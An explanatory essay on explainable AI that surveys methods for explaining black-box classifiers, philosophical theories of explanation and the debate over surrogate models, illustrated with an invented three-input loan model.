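# Explaining black-box models: the methods, and what counts as an explanation

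## Black-box models and the two works on explaining them

A black-box model is a computer model whose outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. Organisations use such models to estimate credit scores, insurance risks and people's health. The people assessed often want to know why the model produced its output, as do the engineers who fix it and the regulators who check it. The field that tries to answer them is called explainable AI (XAI).

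People wanted AI systems to explain themselves before the term "explainable AI" existed. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point to MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s that already had a substantial explanation component. In the 2010s, machine learning began to produce models that were very accurate but that nobody could interpret, and companies used them in decisions about people.

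Two works from the late 2010s still shape the study of how to explain black-box models. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) sorts the available methods by the problem each one solves. *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviews findings from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other.

### Classifiers

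Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function b that takes a record x and returns a label y, written b(x) = y. The record lists the values of a fixed set of inputs, also called features, such as an applicant's income and debts. The label is one of a fixed set of answers, such as *approve* or *reject*.

A learning algorithm takes training data, a table of past records whose correct labels are already known, and searches for a function that reproduces those labels. A lender, for example, would use old loans, with what each borrower's form contained and whether the borrower repaid. The classifier's makers then run it on test data, a second table of labeled records that they kept out of the training. The classifier's accuracy is the share of these records that it labels correctly.

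A model can be highly accurate while arriving at its labels in almost any way, including some very bad ones. This is the main reason people want to examine how it works.

### Secret models and complex models

Guidotti and colleagues call a model a black box if its internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for humans to understand.

A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, does not disclose how it calculates this score, which estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. The calculation might be simple arithmetic, but outsiders can't tell. A model can also be a black box even when it is open, because people can't follow how it reaches its output. A deep neural network computes its output by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. Anyone who has the file can print every number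 in it and, with enough patience, recompute any output, but the numbers contain nothing a person would recognise as a reason. A random forest is a milder example. It pools the votes of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes/no tests. A person can read one small tree, but it is much harder to follow how hundreds of them together produce a result.

The difference matters in practice because disclosure ends secrecy but doesn't make a model less complex. A court could order Northpointe to publish its formula, but publishing a neural network would not make it any simpler.

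Whether a model is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. The definition of a black box in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) covers models that are opaque to their developers, to experts in the field where they operate, or only to the ordinary people who use them. One of the cases that Guidotti and colleagues use to motivate their survey illustrates this.

### Three cases

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of student applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow assessors chose candidates and wrote rules to mimic their choices. By 1979 the program's decisions matched the selection panel's 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and by 1982 it did all of the initial screening. The application form did not record race, so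 the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The program agreed with a biased panel 90 to 95 per cent of the time, so it reproduced the panel's bias. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that it added no new bias. They also reported that many of the staff had no idea what the program contained.

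This case is an awkward one for an argument about black boxes, and Guidotti and colleagues concede that automated discrimination need not come from one. Anyone who opened Franglen's program could read its rules. The program was a black box to colleagues who had never looked, and it stopped being one when the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the law on racial discrimination, investigated in the late 1980s. The commission could prove discrimination because the deductions were written into the rules. If the school had trained a neural network on the same past decisions, the network might well have picked up the same bias, and the commission would have had no 15-point penalty to point to.

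The second case is a classifier that sorted photographs into wolves and husky dogs. It labelled a photograph "wolf" if the background had snow and "husky" if it didn't, whatever the animal looked like. Its makers had hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to test whether people could catch a bad classifier. Guidotti and colleagues wrongly present the result as an accidental artifact of the training data. The case shows that a classifier can rely on the wrong feature and still do well on photographs with the same quirk, but not how often that happens in practice. An older story, in which a military classifier supposedly learned to tell sunny days from overcast ones instead of friendly tanks from enemy tanks, is even weaker evidence. Guidotti and colleagues told it as fact in their preprint, but added in the journal version that it may be hypothetical.

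In the third case, a study of 500,000 consumer records, 29 per cent of the consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three big American credit bureaus. Such a gap can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. Guidotti and colleagues infer that the scoring systems either have very different undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. Another possibility is that the bureaus hold different records on the same person. Someone who sees only the three scores cannot tell which explanation is correct.

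Explanation is not always necessary. Guidotti and colleagues would accept any black box for deciding whether a picture contains a cat, as long as nothing important depends on the answer.

### A map of methods and a review of people

Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale and their four co-authors worked at the University of Pisa and an institute of Italy's national research council. They posted their survey as a preprint in February 2018, and *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal of review articles in computer science, published it that August, at 42 pages. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect in May, and Guidotti and his colleagues read its clauses on automated decisions as creating, to some extent, a right to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved". Legal scholars disagreed about how far the clauses reached. The team worried that the right would have no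 practical effect without technology that could produce such explanations.

There were many methods for explaining black-box models, but they were scattered across papers that tended to use different notions of explanation. The survey classifies every method by the problem it addresses, the form the explanation takes, the type of black box, and the type of data. The problem can be explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting how a model responds to its inputs, or building a readable model in the first place. A researcher who knows what kind of model needs explaining and what kind of explanation would do can look up the candidate methods.

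Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people define, generate, select, evaluate and present explanations. He first posted the review in 2017, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2019. He proposes that people who build explanation software should begin from this research, since the software's audience is human.

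Both works identify the same gap. After reviewing the methods, Guidotti and colleagues conclude that there is "no agreement on what an explanation is". Some papers use a set of rules as the explanation, others a decision tree, and others a typical example. Their own working description is that an explanation is an interface between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. They can measure accuracy by counting how often an imitation of the black box gives the same output as the black box. For comprehensibility, the literature offered them little beyond measures of size, such as the depth of a tree or the length of a rule, and they admit that no work seriously measured how comprehensible an explanation is to people.

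Miller's complaint is that most researchers in the field rely on nothing but their own intuition of what a good explanation is. He had some numbers behind this, though not many. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, took the reading list that the organisers of a 2017 workshop on the subject had compiled from the community's suggestions. They judged 17 of its papers to be on topic and checked each for any trace of research on human explanation:

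| What the 17 papers drew on | Papers |
|---|---|
| No research on how people explain | 11 |
| Cited such research | 4 |
| Built an algorithm on such research | 1 |
| Could not be classified | 1 |

Only four of the 17 tested their results with data from human behaviour. Ten did not, and the other three had nothing to test. The paper's subtitle is a warning about "inmates running the asylum", the software designer Alan Cooper's phrase for programmers who design products for themselves rather than for their users.

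Seventeen papers from one reading list is a small sample, and Miller and colleagues call it only illustrative. The scoring was also a little harsh. One paper they praise got a zero because its developers had learned how people judge explanations from their own experiments, without citing the social science. Still, the survey from Pisa offers independent support. The Pisa researchers read far more papers, had no stake in the social sciences, and found nobody who had precisely defined what counts as comprehensible.

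*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports that there is still no consensus on what constitutes an explanation, and that even explanations based on a model's input features, a very common kind, lack an agreed formal definition. Martens and colleagues repeat the line about the inmates and suggest that the question is hard to settle because whether an explanation is good depends on who wants it and what for. A developer looking for a bug needs detail that would overwhelm a rejected borrower, and the short version that suits the borrower may not satisfy a regulator. If Martens and colleagues are right, there may never be a single definition of a *good* explanation, and the useful work is to identify which explanation serves which purpose.

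### The loan model

A small invented lender makes these questions concrete. Its model takes three yes/no inputs about an applicant, written 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- I: the applicant has a steady income.
- D: the applicant has low debt.
- H: the applicant has a long credit history.

The model approves the loan exactly when income is steady and either debt is low or the history is long. In symbols, the rule is I AND (D OR H).

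In this invented world, the true rule for repayment is slightly different. Applicants repay exactly when I AND D is true, meaning they have a steady income and low debt. Credit history does not affect repayment. The three yes/no inputs allow eight kinds of applicant, all equally common.

| Applicant | I | D | H | Model's decision | Would repay? | Model right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | no | yes |
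| | 0 | 0 | 1 | reject | no | yes |
| | 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | no | yes |
| | 0 | 1 | 1 | reject | no | yes |
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | no | yes |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | no | **no** |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | yes | yes |
| | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | yes | yes |

The model approves 3 of the 8 and is right about 7, an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. Its one mistake is on Cleo, who has a steady income, a long history and too much debt. Ana differs from Cleo only in her short history, and from Ben only in her high debt.

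The table includes Cleo to show the difference between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". Martens and colleagues warn that these are different questions, and that even data scientists with experience of causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. The model rejects Ana because her debt is high and her credit history is short, and it would have approved her loan if her history were long. Ana would fail to repay because her debt is high, and a longer history would not change that. An explanation of the model therefore has to mention credit history, while an explanation of repayment has to leave it out.

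The loan model is a black box only in the first sense, by secrecy, because its rule is easy to understand for anyone who can see it. The reader knows the rule, but the explainer, meaning the person or program that has to produce the explanation, does not. The explainer knows what the three inputs are and can submit any applicant and observe the decision. Both assumptions are generous. Guidotti and colleagues point out that a real explainer may have only a fixed set of past decisions, and that a real model may use undisclosed information about a person.

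The toy model's small size also makes it easier to explain, since eight queries are enough to rebuild the whole table. A model with 30 yes/no inputs has more than a billion possible applicants, so its explainer has to work from a sample and estimate the model's outputs for the rest.

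## Deciding what an explanation must be

With eight queries, the explainer of the loan model could give Ana a complete table of the model's decisions, but she could still object that it didn't tell her why the model made them. Researchers disagree about what would answer her. Some define an explanation by how closely it matches the model, and others by what the person gets out of it. A definition that uses only one of these criteria allows some very odd explanations.

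### An interface or an answer

Guidotti and colleagues turn their description of an explanation as an interface into formal definitions. To explain a whole model, the explainer takes the black box b and a dataset D and builds a comprehensible predictor c that mimics b. A second function, ε, derives a set of explanations E from c:

f(b, D) = c, and then ε(c) = E

To explain one outcome, ε takes the black box b, the imitation c and the record x, and returns a single explanation e, written ε(b, c, x) = e.

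Fidelity, the share of records on which c and b agree, measures how well c mimics b. The definitions also require explanations to be "human understandable", but they don't specify mathematically what that means, so E could be Ana's eight-row table, a small decision tree or a hundred pages of formulas. Guidotti and colleagues say in their discussion that factors such as how much time people have and how much they know about the field should matter, but the formulas have no symbol for the person. They also report that only a few of the works they reviewed took the user's expertise into account.

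The definition for whole models is also odd because E describes the logic behind c, the imitation, not the logic behind b, the original. The assumption is that understanding a good imitation is enough to understand the original, which critics of these methods deny.

Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A why-question combines the word "why" with a yes/no question whose answer the asker takes for granted. Someone who asks "Why did the model reject me?" takes for granted that it did. Philosophers call the presupposed fact the explanandum and the answer the explanans. Miller regards why-questions as harder than questions about what happened or how, because the explainer has to work out what would have happened if some of the causes had been different.

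Miller uses "explanation" for two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, someone identifies the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The product is the resulting answer. In the social process, the explainer passes knowledge to the explainee, usually so that the explainee understands the causes. Miller observes that if the explainer's goal is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve that goal better than the true cause. Such an explanation would describe the model poorly even if it won the explainee's trust.

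He also denies that causal attribution, or identifying an event's causes, amounts to explanation. A program that extracts and displays a chain of causes has done part of the cognitive process and left the rest to the user. Miller's later paper *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives an example of attribution in LIME, a popular program that fits a simple formula to a black box's behaviour around one input. If Ana received a printout with the words "debt" and "credit history" and a number beside each, she would still have to work out whether she needed to fix one or both.

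Miller adds that attribution is often the easiest part of the job, since the causes are already formalised inside the model. That is true of a program with explicit rules, but finding the causes may take most of the effort when the model is a neural network or the explainer can't look inside it.

### What philosophers have required

Modern philosophical debate about explanation largely begins with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 proposed that an explanation is a deductive argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, their model requires true premises from which the explanandum follows logically. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must fail without it. An explanation of this kind for Ana would run as follows:

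1. The model approves an applicant exactly when I AND (D OR H).
2. Ana has I = 1, D = 0 and H = 0.
3. Therefore the model rejects Ana.

Whether the first premise counts as a law is debatable. Hempel contrasted laws, such as "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", with accidental truths, such as the fact that everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald. The rule inside one lender's software is much less general than a law of physics. But it does cover future applicants, whereas the fact about the school board doesn't imply that anyone else would have been bald if they had joined.

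A bigger problem is that an argument can meet every condition without explaining its conclusion. From the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, one can deduce the length of the pole's shadow, and the deduction explains the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. The loan model allows the same reversal. Its rule, together with Ana's steady income and her rejection, implies that she has high debt and a short history. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the rejection doesn't explain her debt.

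Irrelevant premises also undermine explanations. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Ana's rejection likewise follows from the fact that the model rejects every applicant with a steady income, high debt and a short history. But her steady income is irrelevant, because the model would have rejected her without it.

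Salmon argued from the flagpole example that an explanation must cite causes, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round. Miller reports that most researchers have given up the deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation. He opens his own discussion with the philosopher David Lewis's definition that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history.

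Lewis's definition excludes both the shadow and the pills, but it still allows a great many explanations, since, as Miller notes, the causes of a physical event go back to the Big Bang. The causal history of Ana's rejection includes her debt, the old loans in the training data, the lender's decision to buy the software and the electricity that ran it. Under this definition, a true remark about the electricity supply would count as an explanation of the rejection, though a poor one.

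James Woodward's theory of causation gives a sharper test. As Fleisher (2022) presents it in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, X is a cause of Y if a surgical change to X produces a specific change in Y across a variety of circumstances. A change is surgical if it doesn't also alter other variables that might cause the change in Y. The explainer can run this test on the loan model by resubmitting Ana's form with one input changed.

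| Change to Ana's form | Model's decision |
|---|---|
| Steady income becomes unsteady | reject |
| High debt becomes low | approve |
| Short credit history becomes long | approve |

Debt and credit history therefore belong in an explanation of the rejection, but income doesn't. The test works unusually well on software because the explainer can change one input and hold everything else fixed, which scientists can rarely do with people or economies. But the test changes a single entry on Ana's form, and a change in her life may alter more than one. If she cleared her debts by leaving a salaried job for better-paid but irregular work, two inputs would change and the model would still reject her.

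In Bas van Fraassen's theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context in which someone asks it determines which alternatives are being considered and what sort of answer is relevant. If Ana is comparing herself with Ben, the relevant answer is her debt; if she is comparing herself with Cleo, it is her short history. A regulator who used the same words might want to know what policy the lender was applying. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, objects that theories of this type lack any objectivity. This worry is less serious for software, because once context has determined which question Ana is asking, the model's behaviour settles whether the answer is true.

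### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the lender writes to Ana that people with as much debt as hers do not repay. In the invented world this is true, and it is a good reason to turn her down. But it doesn't explain why the model turned her down, because the model approved Cleo, who has just as much debt. Miller would call the letter a justification, because it gives a reason why the decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

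The two are easy to confuse because "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, with no purpose behind it, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. When Ana asks "Why did the model reject me?", she could be asking about her inputs or about what the lender was trying to achieve.

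Miller limits his review to causal explanations of particular facts, which he calls everyday explanations, and leaves out non-causal explanation because it poses different challenges. He defends this focus by arguing that users lose trust when they cannot understand specific behaviour or decisions. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) reach a similar view in *Explaining Explanations in AI* by looking at what people request. People ask about a particular decision or model, so an answer needn't appeal to general scientific laws.

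In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) finds this too narrow. Her example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Nora's rejection depends on the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the list of features that represents her, and the output for that list. Kasirzadeh argues that most methods address only the function and the features that matter to its output. She would add facts about the system's design, including mathematical ones. For instance, the law of large numbers helps explain why an insurer can pool its customers' risks, and the choice of what a learning algorithm minimises helps explain what it predicts. She also wants people to judge explanations by social and ethical values, since showing which features mattered gives no reason to trust the prediction.

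Mathematical facts of this kind are of limited use to Ana. The fact that a learning algorithm minimises its errors on past loans applies equally to Ben's approval and her rejection, so it can't explain why the model treated them differently. It is relevant to another question she might ask, which is why the model counts credit history at all when history has no effect on repayment. The rule doesn't answer that, so someone would have to examine the old loans or how the algorithm chose among possible rules. Kasirzadeh is right that a method that looks only at inputs and outputs can't answer this question, although much of the answer would still be causal history in Lewis's broad sense.

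People may also have a moral claim to reasons for how they are treated. Fleisher calls an account of the moral reasons for someone's treatment a normative explanation. Under Fleisher's conditions, if a lender tells an applicant that low income caused the refusal, low income must have driven the decision, and the applicant must be in a position to understand this. The letter to Ana about her debt also fails these conditions, because it gives a respectable reason that is only part of what drove the model's decision. A lender therefore can't give a normative explanation until someone has correctly explained the model.

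### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Martens and colleagues define a good AI explanation by its fit with the recipient's mental model, the working picture that a person has of how something behaves. On its own, this definition would favor explanations that tell people what they already believe. Ana probably assumes that lenders reject people for debt, so "your debt was too high" fits her picture but leaves her unaware of the role of credit history. Because fit doesn't guarantee truth, an explanation must also be true. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed AI advice because the explanation doesn't clash with the doctor's own views, and they put unfaithfulness to the model first in their list of what makes explanations bad.

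Software engineers have had the same difficulty. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions, one of which requires an explanation to make any representative of its target group understand the matter. The paper's own basic definition is weaker, requiring only that a piece of information contribute to such a person's understanding, in a context and with a goal. This is more realistic, since few explanations produce full understanding on their own. But nobody could tell whether a sentence was an explanation without first testing it on someone. The basic definition also leaves open whether the information must be correct, though the paper goes on to propose adding that requirement.

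In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines explaining as giving an account intended to make an outcome understandable, and interpreting as making sense of information. The account should include causes only when the evidence warrants them. It still counts as an explanation if the recipient doesn't understand it, just as a teacher can explain fractions to a class that doesn't follow. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given recipient has understood.

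*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) sets the most detailed requirements. It defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a given language, for a given audience and purpose. A model is explainable if some such representation is accurate, uses language the audience understands, and fulfils the purpose. In this framework, each explanation pairs a hypothesis about what part of the model does with evidence for it. A list of input scores doesn't qualify because it contains no hypothesis, though it may be evidence for one.

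They also require an explanation of how the parts combine. A medical model might compute one risk from age and another from blood pressure, and a user who knew both would still not know whether the model adds or multiplies them. Similarly, if Ana is told only that high debt and a short history count against her, she can't tell whether she needs to improve both or just one. The loan rule has an OR in it, so one improvement is enough, and an explanation that leaves this out could lead her to work on both.

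Merry and colleagues applied their test in full to PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk in clinical use in New Zealand, so the demands are at least achievable for a model of that kind. Their definition requires an explanation to be "understandable by the audience" but, like Guidotti and colleagues, they give no way to measure this. They also let the audience decide which methods of checking a hypothesis are good enough, and an audience can be too easily satisfied.

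### Whether an imitation explains the original

Many explanation methods build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box, and present the surrogate's logic as the explanation. One surrogate for the loan model approves applicants who have steady income and low debt. It agrees with the model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent. Like the model, it rejects Ana, and under its rule the reason is her debt. She would wrongly conclude that a longer credit history couldn't help her. The surrogate's only error is to reject Cleo, whom the model approves and who differs from Ana only in having a longer history.

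Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogate explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". A completely faithful surrogate would be equal to the black box, and nobody would need the original, so every surrogate must be wrong in some cases. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and a user who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of its explanations. Rudin recommends using readable models from the start.

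Rudin's argument works only against surrogates that have to return an answer for every applicant, which is how Rudin uses the word "explanation". A partial explanation can be true without being able to replace the model. For example, "The model rejects everyone with high debt and a short history" is true without exception, but it covers only two of the eight kinds of applicant.

Rudin's better argument is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Models that predict reoffending typically use age and criminal history, and both are correlated with race in the American data. A surrogate that predicts arrest for people because they are black could therefore imitate such a model fairly well, even if the model had no access to race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that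 COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, in a way that a linear model can't capture. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what a model computes.

Suppose every real loan applicant over 40 has a long credit history and no younger applicant does. A surrogate that approves people with a steady income and either low debt or an age over 40 would then agree with the loan model on every applicant, a fidelity of 100 per cent. Ana, who is 30, would conclude from the surrogate that the lender had turned her down partly for her age, but the model has no input for age. Even perfect fidelity on real applicants therefore can't establish that the surrogate uses the same factors as the model.

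Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates with scientific models, which are often false but still useful. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics for most work because they know roughly where it fails, at very large and very small scales. Borrowing from the philosopher Mary Hesse, Mittelstadt and colleagues sort a scientific model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. A user needs to know which is which. A surrogate can then do more than a single explanation, because the user can explore "what if" questions with it. A surrogate is "at worst misleading" if the user lacks that knowledge, and they complain that researchers mostly avoid establishing where their approximations hold.

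Páez draws a more radical conclusion from the same resemblance. Explanations in Hempel's tradition must be true, and Páez thinks this is impossible for an opaque network, because nobody can trace its decisions to particular causal paths through its layers and chance plays a part in how it is built. He would give up on explanation in this strict sense and aim for understanding, which can tolerate some falsehood. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls the useful simplifications of science "felicitous falsehoods", and Páez would judge surrogates the same way. His premise is doubtful. A network trained with randomness can still give the same output each time it gets the same input. A true description of a large network can't be both complete and short, but the three changes to Ana's form yielded true causal statements without anyone looking inside the network.

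Fleisher offers the most careful defence of surrogates against the charge that they merely rationalise. Critics argue that surrogates compute something different from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, and so give what some call "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts both differences but denies that the conclusion follows, because people can learn something real from a false model. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, and a well-known model of how vampire bats came to share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher distinguishes useful idealisations from plain mistakes partly by their benefits: they make the subject simple enough to grasp, mark some factors as making no difference, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME's formulas can do all of this.

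The wolf and husky classifier gives him some support. LIME approximated that classifier with a much simpler formula, and its output still pointed to the snow, the flaw that the makers had planted. But this is only one case, and the flaw was glaring.

The comparison with the gas law fails because it ignores what the user knows. Chemists know the conditions under which the law works. They also know that molecules interact, so they recognise its assumption of zero interaction as a deliberate simplification. Ana has no such knowledge. When a surrogate leaves out her credit history, she will conclude that the lender did not use it, which is false in her case. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) makes the related criticism that most current surrogates lack rigorous assurances. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that science has never required strict fidelity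 to the truth, but sees a need to distinguish idealisations from deceptive "explanations".

Woodward's test offers a way to do this, at least when the explainer can query the model freely. For Ben, the surrogate "steady income and low debt" is a good explanation, because it and the model respond alike to a change in any one input on his form. For Ana, they respond differently when her credit history changes. The surrogate that mentions age also fails, because it approves an invented 50-year-old with a steady income, high debt and a short credit history, whom the model rejects. A surrogate can therefore explain some people's decisions correctly and others' incorrectly, and its overall fidelity doesn't show which. The explainer has to compare it with the black box on the changes that the person is asking about.

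## Choosing what to explain, or building a transparent model instead

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish four problems. Ana wants to know about one decision, a regulator would rather know the lender's whole policy, and the engineer who maintains the model might want a chart of how it responds to each input. The fourth problem is to train a model that people can read and use it instead, which only the lender can do.

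### The four problems

Three of the problems start from an existing black box b. The fourth, transparent box design, starts from data alone.

| Problem | What goes in | What comes out | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b and a dataset D | a readable imitation c of the whole model, with a set of explanations E | f(b, D) = c, then ε(c) = E |
| Outcome explanation | b, D and one record x | a readable imitation c, with one explanation e of the output for x | f(b, D) = c, then ε(b, c, x) = e |
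| Inspection | b and D | a picture or text v that represents b's behaviour | f(b, D) = v |
| Transparent box design | D, with correct labels | a readable predictor c | L(D) = c |

For the regulator, a perfect model explanation would be the loan model's rule, which is to approve applicants who have a steady income and either low debt or a long credit history.

Ana, whose credit application was rejected, needs only an outcome explanation, such as "your debt is high and your credit history is short". The simple model behind it has to match the black box only for applicants like her. For people with steady incomes, as Ana has, the rule "approve if debt is low or the credit history is long" matches it well enough.

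Inspection would suit the engineer. A simple chart could show the share of applicants the model approves at each value of each input. That share rises from 0 to 75 per cent when income goes from unsteady to steady, and from 25 to 50 per cent when debt goes from high to low or credit history goes from short to long. The engineer would see that the model uses credit history but relies most on income. But the chart doesn't directly show that low debt and a long history can substitute for each other.

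If the lender chose transparent design, it would train a new model on its records of who repaid. In the invented world, a good learning algorithm would find the rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low", which predicts repayment perfectly even though it was an imperfect surrogate for the old model. The new model would still reject Ana, but only because of her debt, and it would not explain why the old model rejected her last month.

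### Sorting the methods

Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the type of explanation they produce, the type of black box they explain and the type of data they work on. The explanations include decision trees, rules, weights on the inputs, highlighted regions of an image, and prototypes, which are typical examples of a class. The summary table in their preprint lists 54 methods. Of these, 22 explain whole models, seven explain single outcomes, 13 inspect models and 12 build transparent ones. Forty of the 54 work only on tabular data, and just two are specifically for text.

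Some methods only submit inputs to the black box and record its outputs, so they work on any model. Trepan, a 1996 program that imitates a model with a decision tree, is one of these, although its makers presented it as a tool for neural networks. Other methods need access to the model's internals. For example, a method that measures how much the trees in a random forest differ from each other can't be used on a neural network. Ana's lawyer, who can at best submit applications, could use only the first kind.

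### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Accuracy compares a model's predictions with the true outcomes, while fidelity uses the same calculation to compare them with the black box's outputs. Neither measures whether people can understand the model, so papers in the survey judge that by the model's size, which for a linear formula is the number of non-zero weights.

Size is a poor stand-in, because the same function can have several sizes. All four descriptions below match the loan model on every applicant:

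| Description of the loan model | Size |
|---|---|
| Approve if income is steady and (debt is low or history is long) | 3 conditions |
| Approve if income is steady and debt is low; also approve if income is steady and history is long | 4 conditions |
| A tree that tests income, then debt, then history | depth 3, with 4 end points |
| 2 points for steady income, 1 for low debt, 1 for long history; approve at 3 points | 3 weights |

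The points version is as short as the first, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to see that nobody gets a loan without a steady income. The two-rule version has the most conditions but is perhaps the easiest to apply. A lender has no common unit for judging whether a depth of 3 is simpler than three weights. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they compared 16 kinds of transparent model in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They decided that interpretability isn't objectively comparable across such different kinds, and ranked the models by predictive performance.

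Even among models of the same form, size can be a misleading measure of how easy a model is to understand. In an ordered list of ten rules, the first rule that fits a person decides the case, so one applicant may need to read one rule and another all ten. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the average number of conditions checked per person would be a fairer measure. They also observe that experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a smaller one. A count of conditions also doesn't reflect what the conditions mean, so "debt is low" and "index 7 exceeds 0.31" each count as one.

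### The revised schemes, and models that write

Several members of the Pisa group later revised the scheme. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) recounts the four problems but labels each method by three distinctions, and inspection no longer has its own label. A method is either transparent by design or post-hoc, meaning that it explains an already trained model. It is also either global or local, and it works either on any model or on only one kind.

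The revised scheme is organised around the explanation the user will receive. Users start from their type of data (tables, images or text) and choose among the explanations available for it. These now include counterfactuals (changed inputs that would have produced a different output), which were missing from the 2018 list. Bodria and colleagues also define complexity as the effort a user needs to understand an explanation. This is a better definition than size, but measuring effort requires an experiment, while size could simply be counted. In the 2023 journal version, they add time series and graphs, and concede that no objective measure can yet identify the best explanation method.

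Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, merged more than 50 surveys into one scheme. They argue that the familiar distinctions, such as local versus global explanations, cover only a small part of what matters in applications. They also define correctability, which is whether a person can make targeted changes to the system so that it decides correctly.

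The 2018 definitions assume that a model returns one label from a fixed set, but many systems now return paragraphs. The definitions can still be made to fit a language model, because it picks each word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose, though, that the lender uses a language model to write Ana's rejection letter, and the letter wrongly mentions a missed payment. Ana would want to know why the letter contains that false claim, and she would learn little from a separate explanation for each word.

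Fidelity is also hard to measure for text by counting matching outputs, because two letters that give the same reason in different words would count as a disagreement. Language models can also write explanations of their own output, which may not describe how the model works. The 2018 scheme has no category for these, because in that scheme a separate function produces the explanation.

### How transparent models learn

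A lender that can build an accurate transparent model does not need to imitate or inspect a black box, so lenders should try a transparent model first. The usual candidates are rule lists, small decision trees and additive models.

Rudin poses the search for a good rule list or tree as a trade between mistakes and size. The algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × size

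where error is the share of training records the model gets wrong. The number λ is the amount of error its makers would accept to make the model one unit smaller. For a rule list, size can be the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, three lists trained on the lender's repayment records would score as follows:

| Rule list | Error | Rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
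| If income is steady and debt is low, approve; otherwise reject | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| If income is steady and debt is low, approve; else if income is steady and history is long, approve; otherwise reject | 0.125 | 2 | 0.145 |

The one-rule list scores best. If the lender raised λ to 0.3, "reject everyone" would score best instead, because the penalty for a single rule would then outweigh the errors that rule prevents.

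Finding the best list is difficult because the number of possible lists grows very quickly as inputs are added. Older algorithms are greedy, meaning that they repeatedly add whichever condition helps most at that point, then prune at the end. Rudin warns that such a method might use 200 conditions where five would work as well. CORELS, a program that Rudin and collaborators developed, finds the best list and proves that it is the best. It can skip most candidates because later rules in a list cannot undo an earlier rule's mistakes. If the opening rules already score worse than the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with them.

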